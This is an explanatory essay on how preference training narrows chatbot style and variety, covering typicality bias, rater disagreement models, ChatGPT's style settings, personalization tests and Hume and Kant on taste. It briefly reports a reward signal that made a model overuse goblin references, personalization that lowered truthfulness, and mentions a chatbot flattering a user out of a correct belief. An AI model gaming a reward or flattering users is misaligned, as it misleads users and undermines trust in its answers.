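Some of the fall would occur even with an excellent model. If every answer averages close to 4 out of 5, most of the differences between averages may be chance, which no model can predict. Averages are also less certain when raters disagree more. To separate these effects from a real weakness in the models, researchers could check how well the average from half the raters predicts the other half's on the same items.

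### A shared liking for the familiar

Raters don't need different tastes for training to make a chatbot predictable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people share a liking for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to process. Their model of a rater's judgement is:

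reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. If α is above zero, raters favour predictable answers even when they are no more useful.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in the original HelpSteer dataset, using only pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

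This is good evidence that predictability and approval are correlated, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity, grammar and relevance, and a base model usually assigns higher probability to clear, grammatical text. Some of α may therefore reflect good judgement. Readers may also differ in how much they like familiar writing. Raters of cartoon captions tended to prefer entries worded like many others, whereas expert readers of fiction gave lower ratings to excerpts with features typical of AI prose.

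Even a small bias could have a large effect when many answers are equally good. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, training in that case raises each answer's original probability to a power, 1 + α/β, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a base model tells three equally funny coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a power of 2 raises the first joke's share to 66%, and a power of 6 raises it to 95%. In the paper's example, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same pun about getting "mugged".

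Averaging and typicality bias would have different effects if all raters had the same taste. There would be no differences to average, but a shared liking for familiar writing would still narrow the chatbot's output. A developer could test this by training one chatbot on votes from people with similar tastes and another on votes from a mixed group, then comparing the style and variety of their answers.

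### Habits from before the voting stage

Much of the narrowing happens before a chatbot learns from preferences. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed four open models through training, asking each one the same 100 open-ended questions 50 times. The models' answers were already very similar after the stage where they learn to imitate example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more similar.

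Fortier and colleagues suspected that the model's favourite ideas came from an even earlier stage, when it learned to predict documents. To check, they trained a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The new model still clearly favoured certain metaphors for most of the topics, such as time as a river. Adding one training example of the favourite metaphor for a topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model continued to compare time to a river.

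They conclude that this stage can amplify a model's habits but not introduce new ones. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the strange food metaphor after five to seven copies. Preference training can repeat a lesson far more often than that, so it could plausibly create new habits as well as strengthen old ones.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. They compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

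| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate only two other models, which may explain its large early loss of variety. Instruct started from the version of Think produced by that imitation stage. Training on a broader set of examples restored some variety, but preference training reduced it again. A GPT model had judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so the 23-point loss can't be attributed simply to divided human tastes.

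Losing variety isn't always bad. On creative writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories fell into about 6.9 distinct kinds, while those from the finished Think and Instruct models fell into only 2.6. Yet an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half its comparisons. Some of the base model's variety probably came from bad stories.

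The finished Think model also used more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. A reader might find one story fresh and notice the repetition only after seeing several. Raters usually compare two answers to one prompt, so they have little chance to penalize a plot that the chatbot keeps reusing.

### How alike chatbots' answers are

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that different chatbots also resemble one another. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. On average, the 50 most similar answers to an open-ended request came from about eight different models. They left open whether the cause was the training documents, later training or something else.

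Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, instead of the two clusters originally described. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers about time, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Rivers also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models. The original description was wrong, but the answers were still very repetitive. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so it was an unusually favourable example for showing repetition.

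Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request used different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and the other as a thief, they typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.

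In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity, even with a setting meant to increase variety. This is still two to three times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore accept that some excess similarity remains but don't think the evidence establishes a "hivemind". The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The figure would be one if every model's answers were distinct and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

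Neither study shows how varied people's answers to these requests would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so chatbots may be reproducing a human habit faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts, but dropped the answers because they suspected a language model had written most of them.

Other research does compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu used language models to simulate groups of people, and no model matched the variety of real groups. Models trained on preferences generally showed less variety than those trained only to follow instructions.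 Chatbots are therefore probably less varied than people on some tasks, though creativity tests aren't typical of what users ask.

Different companies' models may also be growing more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' answers (0 means the same meaning) fell from about 0.50 among the oldest models to below 0.40 among the newest. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues didn't adjust for length or layout, so part of the change could come from newer models presenting their lists in the same way.

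A chatbot with a narrow default may still be able to produce other ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write several answers at once and state a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The probabilities may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100 of them, but 77.6% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

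## Serving different tastes through settings and personal models

A chatbot that can write in several voices can use different ones with different people. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose some aspects of its style. Researchers have trained reward models to predict how much people will disagree about an answer, and have tested whether a chatbot can learn one person's taste from a profile or past conversations.

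### ChatGPT's style settings

ChatGPT already had a few presets, including Cynic and Nerd, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025. The update added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In December, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists.

*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) describes ChatGPT's style menu as it stood in October. Users pick one of seven base styles, including Default, then set each of four characteristics to More, Default or Less. That makes 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴), but they cover some matters of taste better than others.

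| Matter of taste | Closest setting |
|---|---|
| Length | No separate control, though Efficient leaves out extra words |
| Layout | Headers and lists |
| Technical depth | No separate control, though Professional uses more jargon |
| Formality | Professional |
| Warmth | Warmth, enthusiasm, or the Friendly style |
| Humour | Quirky (playful) or Cynical (sarcastic) |

Raters disagree about length more often than about any other question of style, yet length has no separate setting. Someone who wants short, warm answers could choose the Efficient base style and turn warmth up, or write a custom instruction, which applies to every chat. Custom instructions, saved memories and requests made during a conversation can all override a base style.

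The sample answers on OpenAI's help page differ in content as well as tone, although the page says a base style changes only how ChatGPT communicates. When a user wants quick advice before a big presentation, the Friendly answer recommends taking two slow breaths and making eye contact with a friendly face. The Efficient answer recommends choosing one core message and repeating it. A well-prepared but nervous speaker needs the Friendly answer's advice more, even if they prefer the Efficient tone.

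The characteristics have the same problem. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down should leave an answer just as long and complete. The warmer and cooler sample answers about preparing for a job interview are both 26 words long, but only the cooler one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

#### How many people use them, and whether they work

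There seems to be no public count of how many people change these settings. Komando writes that most people have never opened them, but this is an impression. The best figure comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that the Nerdy style produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If each of the six current alternatives had been as popular as Nerdy, Default would still have produced about 82% of responses. But Nerdy may have been less popular than the others, and a share of responses gives more weight to heavy users.

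There is equally little evidence on whether the model's answers match the chosen settings. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer who spent a weekend with the new controls found that they worked instantly. Even with emoji set to Less, ChatGPT may use a few in casual chat, though it should leave them out of informational answers. A proper test would have people who don't know which settings were used compare many answers and check whether the content changed along with the style.

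A style's habits can also spread to answers for people who never chose it. After GPT-5.1 came out, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of the Nerdy style, where a reward signal meant to encourage playful language tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate per response was about 80 times that of the other styles.

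But during training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, but the next model, GPT-5.5, still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. All the styles come from one underlying model, so rewarding jokes for the few users who want them can make everyone's answers more jokey.

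### Reward models that predict disagreement

Settings help people who know what they want and say so. A developer still has to train the chatbot on votes from people who disagree, and an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which can't distinguish a mediocre answer from a divisive one. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict both the mean (μ) and the variance (σ²) of the scores that different people would give each answer.

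The model treats people's scores for an answer as a bell curve. For a pair of answers, the difference between one person's two scores is then also a bell curve, with:

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ allows for people who judge similar answers similarly. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it according to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. They then divided the curve into ranges that match the raters' labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The cut-offs for B are the same with the signs reversed.

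The area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of raters who would choose that label. Training adjusts the means and variances until these shares match the real votes as closely as possible.

Suppose that in two pairs of answers, A's mean score is 0.5 higher than B's and ρ is zero. Each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first pair and 2 in the second.

| Predicted label | Pair with similar opinions | Pair with divided opinions |
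|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 8% | 36% |
| A slightly better | 42% | 14% |
| Tie | 42% | 14% |
| B slightly better | 8% | 12% |
| B significantly better | Under 1% | 24% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same gap of 0.5 would give A a 62% chance of winning in both pairs. The new model also favours A in both, but it predicts that a quarter of raters will strongly object in the second pair.

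To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight they tuned on separate examples. The result is low when the means are close together compared with the spread of opinion. With λ set to 1, the two invented pairs get −0.5 and −3.5, so the second looks more contested.

For HelpSteer2's five-point scores, they also trained a classifier that predicts how many people would give each score. They treat an answer as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely, which they measure by multiplying the two probabilities.

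#### How well they detect a split

The table shows two results for each model. Accuracy is how often the model favoured the same answer as a rater. Detection is how often it distinguished a pair of answers that strongly divided raters from a pair on which they agreed. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing (0.5) on detection.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
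|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignored ties and didn't distinguish slight preferences from significant ones. The new method uses both ties and preference strength, which seems to have helped, and it detects splits without losing accuracy.

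Even 0.648 is too low for a trainer to rely on the classifier's result for a single pair. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs strongly divide raters, and a trainer sets the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of the others. If its scores follow bell curves, it will catch about 57 of the 150 divisive pairs and flag 170 other pairs, so about three-quarters of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

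The bell curve fits some disagreements badly. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, the scores have two peaks, but the model has to predict one wide peak with many people in the middle. The model also can't predict a negative correlation between two answers' scores, although people who particularly like the long necklace answer may particularly dislike the short one. It can make up for this only by predicting larger variances.

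#### What a trainer could do with a detected split

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs from training or handling them specially. Removing a pair keeps the reward model from learning to prefer either answer from it, but the chatbot keeps whatever style it already had. A trainer could instead reduce the reward for the majority's answer, or pay for more votes on flagged pairs only, which would cost less than collecting many votes on every pair. If raters disagree about style, the trainer could also use each answer as an example for a different setting.

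This last option requires knowing what the split is about, which the detector doesn't identify. Zhang and colleagues used their detector to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an LLM judge, and read the 50 it ranked as most divisive. In 21 cases the models' answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was unclear. So at least some of the most divisive prompts involved much more than taste. The researchers recommend dropping such prompts from general tests of ability, because the judge always favoured the answer that complied.

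A mean and a variance also describe a population. They can show that many people will dislike a joke, but a chatbot needs information about a particular user to decide whether to tell that person the joke.

### Can a model use a profile?

The easiest way to personalize a model is to tell it what a person likes. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges given this information could pick the answer that suited the person. They made 288 profiles by combining 18 sets of values, drawn from real survey responses, with 16 style combinations that varied in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

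Given a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The gap suggests that models struggle to find the relevant statements in a long profile, but the 99% figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only examples that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions.

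The 75% also measures more than style. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models tended to choose the one with the preferred style, even when the profile contained four statements of each kind. These models may therefore follow stated tastes more easily than stated values.

Without a profile, most of the models favoured answers that were wordy, formal and hard to read. For a user who wants the opposite, the profile has to overcome that tendency.

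### Inferring taste from past conversations

People rarely write profiles, so a chatbot would usually have to infer their taste, and it could rely on stereotypes to do so. For example, it might infer that someone who writes enthusiastically wants enthusiastic answers, and an LLM judge that made the same inference would give its answers the top score.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, designed a test in which such assumptions don't help. They gave each simulated user a writing style, such as enthusiastic or dry, and randomly linked each style to a preferred kind of answer. Enthusiastic writers might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in another. A judge's own preference for persuasive answers then helps a model about as often as it hurts, so a model that ignores the user should win half the time.

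The most successful method used a classifier, trained on 4,000 simulated users, to predict a new user's strongest preference from their earlier prompts. The method then turned that prediction into an instruction for the chatbot. The table shows how often Qwen-3.5-27B's answers with this instruction suited the user better than its ordinary answers, excluding ties.

| Information about the user | Wins for each loss | Share of wins |
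|---|---|---|
| One earlier prompt | 1.52 | 60% |
| Two earlier prompts | 1.79 | 64% |
| Four earlier prompts | 2.21 | 69% |
| The preference itself | 2.88 | 74% |

These are good results for so little text, but one part of the task is easier in the test than it would be with real people. Within each run, everyone who writes the same way wants the same kind of answer, so the classifier can learn the link from other users. Real people who write equally enthusiastically may want opposite things. A classifier could not distinguish such people by the style of their prompts and would need their reactions to earlier answers.

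The method also lowered accuracy from 81% to about 71% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 93% to 79% on a test of age bias. Losing about ten points on truthfulness is a lot to give up for a preferred tone, though Spohn and colleagues call the side effects generally small.

#### Keeping a user happy over many sessions

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots over longer relationships. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 users with detailed personalities and talked to each chatbot for ten sessions. After every reply, it scored up to seven qualities from 1 to 5, including how well the length, formality and humour suited the user.

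GPT-5 had the highest average, 3.94, but scored only 3.49 on length because it often wrote long answers for people who wanted short ones. Across all five models, the lowest scores were for humour (3.40), formality (3.42) and length (3.43).

Scores tended to rise over the first three sessions and fall over the next three. The later sessions were also harder, with more changes of subject and more emotional questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models forgot what they had learned. Keeping a running summary of the user's preferences raised the scores of the two best models by 2% to 3% but didn't help the others.

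Remembering facts about users didn't guarantee pleasing them. Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy, yet DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher for likability. General quality may explain part of this difference, since a well-written reply could please almost any simulated user. Rahman and colleagues didn't check whether replies suited their intended user better than other users.

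#### One person, two settings

The same person may want terse answers at work and chatty ones at home. The memory test by Li and colleagues covers this, with 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life. Some concern behaviour, such as when to ask before acting. Over 99 sessions, the simulated users reacted to what the assistant did but never named the setting they wanted.

The table compares assistants without memory, assistants that kept written notes in a file, and assistants that searched a store of past conversations.

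| Result | No memory | Notes in a file | Searchable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right setting | 49.6% | 59.2% | About 50% |
| Right both at work and at home, where these differed | 21.8% | 14.4% | 20–22% |
| Right both before and after a preference changed | 11.2% | 25.4% | 11–15% |

Random choices would have been right 45.2% of the time, so even the notes gave a modest advantage. The searchable stores failed mostly because they looked for text similar to the user's latest message, which returned earlier conversations on the same subject and left out complaints about the assistant's manner. In one case, the search found a reminder that the assistant had sent unprompted but missed the user's objection to it.

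The notes helped assistants keep up when a user changed their mind, but the assistants often applied a preference in the wrong context. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal session, and the assistant recorded this as a general rule and applied it at work. Only 18 preferences differed between work and home, so the drop from 21.8% to 14.4% is uncertain, but the notes clearly didn't solve the problem.

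Assistants can also fail to follow a preference they know. When Li and colleagues told the assistants which setting to use, the assistants chose it almost every time. Yet only 60% of replies followed the setting well for the five hardest settings, which included terse answers and hidden reasoning, compared with 95% for the others. The assistants kept adding explanations that the user didn't want. The experiments on brevity found that making assistants write less could also remove useful content.

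### How much a chatbot can learn about one person

Even a steady taste takes many observations to identify. Suppose a user prefers short answers but picks the shorter one only 70% of the time, because of differences in content and occasional slips. The majority of five choices would show the right preference 84% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 15 choices. At that rate, learning all 28 preferences in Li and colleagues' test separately would take 420 choices between pairs of answers, far more than most people will make.

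A chatbot can learn a user's taste faster by using data from similar users, as the classifier did, but it risks stereotyping. Demographic groups are a poor way to find similar users because they predict individual judgements weakly. A user's corrections, such as "shorter, please", are more informative than many choices made without explanation. The chatbot still has to decide whether a correction applies to one answer, one kind of task or every future conversation.

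That decision is harder because users' moods change. OpenAI's help page gives sample answers for someone who has waited an hour for a reply to a message and asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." A base style applies to all chats, so a user who chose Efficient for debugging code might find this answer cold on an anxious evening. If they ask for something gentler and ChatGPT saves this as a lasting preference, its answers about code may also include reassurance.

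### Users who choose nothing

Chatbots with settings or personal models still need a default for new users and for people who never open the settings menu. Some users will also refuse to let a company build a profile of them. Ghate and colleagues argue that developers should ask permission before building a profile and let users inspect or delete what it contains.

ChatGPT users who never change the settings still get a style that someone chose. OpenAI describes this Default style as clear and neutral, but its sample answers have plenty of personality. The Default answer to a question about ants calls them "basically tiny mushroom farmers", while the Efficient answer says only that several species cultivate fungi for food.

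The default also affects people who use the controls. More and Less are relative to Default, so if OpenAI makes Default warmer, a user who asked for less warmth may get a warmer chatbot too. A fixed scale, like the five levels of formality in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, would avoid this if each level kept the same meaning when the model changed. New users could set their level by choosing among a few sample answers, though the developer would still have to choose a default for anyone who skipped this step.

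## Can a guideline legitimately settle a matter of taste?

A developer that sets a default style should be able to explain why raters and users should accept it. Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, so they must choose the 20-word answer about sliced apples over the 150-word one. The developer could be making any of the claims in the table.

| Claim | Applied to the apple answers | What would support it |
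|---|---|---|
| Quality | The 20-word answer is better, and anyone who prefers the other is mistaken | A standard of taste |
| Popularity | Most users would choose the 20-word answer | Votes from people who resemble the users |
| House style | This chatbot answers such questions briefly | Authority over the product, and fair terms for its users |

Raters who follow the rule will vote the same way whichever claim the developer has in mind, but the meaning of their votes depends on the claim. If brevity is only a house style, a vote for the 20-word answer shows that it fits the product, and a reward model trained on such votes doesn't measure quality in general. NVIDIA's 2024 guideline told raters to prefer the shorter answer in a tie, and NVIDIA then released the preferences to the public. NVIDIA is entitled to choose how its own chatbots write, but another developer who trains on the dataset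 adopts that choice, perhaps without knowing it.

OpenAI mostly makes the two weaker claims. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, which is a prediction about users. The *Model Spec* (2025) says that defaults won't suit every user or context. But OpenAI labelled the reply about a "decadent latte" a "violation", and a rater could easily take that label as a verdict on the writing.

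### Hume's good judges

To claim that one answer is better, a developer needs a standard that doesn't just restate what some people like. The philosopher David Hume tried to provide one in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thinks people treat all tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. They may then accept that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right. They abandon this view when the difference in merit is large. For example, anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

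Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling and not a property of the object, but he argues that some properties of objects tend to produce the feeling and that some people are better at noticing them. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

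Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good judges, who have good sense, notice fine details, have practised, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. Good sense includes judging a work by how well it serves its purpose, and freedom from prejudice includes taking the point of view of the audience it was written for. Both would help a rater who has to imagine what a stranger wanted.

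In the apple pair, the 150-word answer doesn't repeat itself, and the two sides disagree only about whether its extra detail is worth reading. If it gave the advice about lemon juice twice, a good judge would notice. That fault would be like the key in the barrel, because other people would recognise it once someone pointed it out.

Hume thinks no standard can settle cases like this, because temperament and the customs of an age or country produce differences for which nobody is to blame. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers "conciseness and energy", while another enjoys "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression". He thinks it pointless to argue about such preferences and says a critic who approves of only one style is mistaken. So although Hume believed in a standard of taste, he would support a rule against repetition but not the claim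 that the short apple answer is better.

His tolerance doesn't extend to morals. He thinks a poem has a real fault if it describes vicious behaviour without any sign of disapproval. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters a user out of a correct belief has done something wrong, even if the user likes its tone.

Choosing the good judges becomes circular if a developer picks people because they like the right answers. Hume replies that whether someone has good sense and notices details is a question of fact. A developer could test this by planting a contradiction or a repeated sentence in some answers and seeing which raters find it. Ouyang and colleagues chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. The test would be fairer, because agreement may only show a similar temperament. But it would only show good perception, and a rater who finds every planted fault may still like long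 answers.

Hume's own example is also a reason to be wary of confident judgements of taste. He thought ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby equal to Milton. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and far fewer people read Addison. By Hume's own test of lasting admiration across ages and countries, he seems to have mistaken the fashion of his circle for good judgement.

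The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume's old-fashioned vocabulary invites conflicting readings. His standard of taste is ambiguous in a way that matters for guidelines, because he first describes it as a rule but ends up with the verdict of a group of people. A developer who followed the idea of a group verdict would show raters many examples that good judges had agreed on, and would rely less on written principles.

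### Kant on beauty and proof

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates liking something from calling it beautiful. If someone says that Canary wine is pleasant, they should be happy to add "to me". But someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone else to agree, and thinks that people who don't are missing something.

According to Kant, neither a rule nor a show of hands can prove that a poem is beautiful. He imagines a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, although his friends and the public disagree. They can't argue him out of it. He may change his mind later, but only once practice has sharpened his own judgement.

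On this view, a guideline can't replace a rater's own judgement of taste, and agreement that comes from following a rule isn't evidence of beauty.

Kant probably wouldn't count the apple pair as a question of beauty. A rater who just enjoys short answers is like the wine drinker, and has no reason to demand that others agree. If the rater says instead that the short answer is better for a parent packing a lunchbox, that is a claim about usefulness, which people can test. Choosing between the two poems about an optimistic goldfish is closer to what Kant meant by a judgment of beauty. A rater may think that everyone ought to prefer one of them, but a developer can't prove this by writing it into a guideline.

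### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Philosophers call a dispute like the one over the apples a faultless disagreement. In *Faultless disagreement*, Kölbel defines it as a situation in which one person believes a proposition, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. He finds the idea most convincing in matters of taste, where neither person would improve by giving up their belief. If he is right, a developer who trains raters out of their taste for long answers makes their votes more consistent without improving their judgement.

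The main objection is that the definition seems to contradict itself. Suppose one rater believes that the 20-word answer is better and another believes that this is false. One of these beliefs must be false, and believing something false is a mistake, so one of the raters has made a mistake.

One view is that when two raters prefer different answers, each means "better by my standards". Both can then be right, but they don't disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Relativists say the raters do disagree about a single proposition, which can be true from one rater's perspective and false from the other's. But if each rater is right from their own perspective, it is unclear why either should object to what the other believes.

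A different approach treats the argument as a dispute over what to do. Zeman (2022), in *Illocutionary Disagreement in the Aesthetic Realm*, discusses a view on which people who disagree are proposing commitments to each other and refusing them, and asks whether it works as well for aesthetic words as for other words of taste. Either way, the view fits the writing of a guideline well. A team member who says that the short answer is better is proposing that the chatbot should answer briefly. A colleague who refuses is in real conflict with them, because the chatbot can have only one default, though neither needs to believe anything false.

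There may still be a fact about which apple answer is better. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with a realist account of what judgements of taste mean. But a developer can't base a rule on a fact that nobody knows how to find. If both groups of raters have read carefully and know the same things, and each group votes the same way again a month later, the developer has no independent way to tell which group is right. The claim of quality is therefore much easier to defend for faults than for styles.

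### Who should decide

Experts are well suited to finding faults. An experienced editor will see that an answer makes the same point twice or that a story contradicts itself, and most users would be glad to have these faults removed. On a question like the apple pair, experts' preferences have no special authority, even by Hume's account, and experts with similar training, like the creative writing students and graduates who judged the AI imitations, may all lean the same way. Hume would also want a judge to consider the audience, which an expert fails to do when marking down a bedtime story for lacking irony.

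Prolific has tried a statistical substitute for good judges. It rebuilt its HUMAINE ranking after removing the estimated influence of flattery, length and unfounded confidence on people's votes, and calls the result a "taste board". The two rankings correlate at 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 5th to 10th. This suggests that adjusting the votes rarely changes which model comes out ahead. However, Prolific had to decide in advance which influences to remove. It treated a preference for longer answers as a distortion, and so settled part of the question that good judges were supposed to answer.

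A majority vote can support a claim of popularity if the voters resemble the users, but the majority preference may differ between countries. In HUMAINE, models that are strong on substance tend to do better in the US, and models that are strong on style tend to do better in the UK. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher with Americans than with the British, and the reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. Even if the average differences behind these gaps are small, they resemble the differences between countries that Hume thought blameless.

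Voters may also be choosing on style more often. Prolific estimates that the share of contests won on surface qualities has risen from 6.6% towards 9% as models have become more evenly matched in substance. A developer who keeps following the majority will therefore follow its taste in presentation more often.

Majority rule is hard on people with unusual tastes. A voter who loses an election on one issue may win on the next, but a user who likes long answers loses every time they ask a question. The losses also add up across different matters of taste. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of length, layout, formality, warmth and humour, and a person's taste on one says nothing about their taste on the others. The share of users who are in the majority on all five is:

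0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If users' tastes on each question were unrelated, a default that follows the majority on every question would suit only about 8% of users completely, even though it would be the most popular of the 32 possible combinations. Real tastes are probably related, so the true figure could be higher.

The developer has authority over matters of taste because somebody has to choose, and the developer builds the product and answers for it. It doesn't need better taste or majority support. Competition is one check on this authority. OpenAI trusts that companies building products on its models will lose customers in an open market if their rules are too restrictive. The same argument would apply to OpenAI, as long as its users can leave easily. But someone whose employer chose the chatbot can't leave, and people may be reluctant to give up years of saved conversations. Switching also helps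 less if rival chatbots write in much the same way.

Users therefore need fair terms as well as a choice of product. They should be able to find out what the house style is and change it without making the answers worse. OpenAI lets users override most of its style rules, which meets part of this condition. But in the brevity experiments, chatbots told to write less also left out things people needed. Permission to override the default isn't enough to make the terms fair if users who like short answers miss information they need.

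Leaving style to each user works well when only that user will read the answer. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026. Newsroom America reported that the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer but stay objective unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side. In March, OpenAI had explained this difference by calling truthfulness and objectivity "anchors for trust" that shouldn't drift without an explicit instruction.

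This arrangement depends on knowing which qualities are style. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI wrongly treated some values, including kindness, as style. If kindness is a value, a user's preference for blunt answers justifies leaving out pleasantries but not being cruel. User choice also has limits when someone else will read the text. If a user who enjoys sarcasm asks for help with a letter to a grieving friend, the friend's taste matters more than the user's.

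### The case for a house style

A newspaper's style guide tells its reporters whether to write "per cent" or "%", and how to refer to people after their first mention. Neither form is truer, but the editor chooses one so that readers aren't distracted and reporters don't have to argue about it every day. A developer can defend a house style on similar grounds.

One argument for guidelines, which OpenAI made in 2025, is that they make a chatbot predictable. Someone who often asks for code benefits from knowing whether the chatbot will explain it or simply supply it. However, the chatbot only needs to be consistent with each user. If it always explained code to one person and never to another, both could predict what it would do. The argument is stronger for new users and for teams who share a product, since the chatbot has no personal history to follow.

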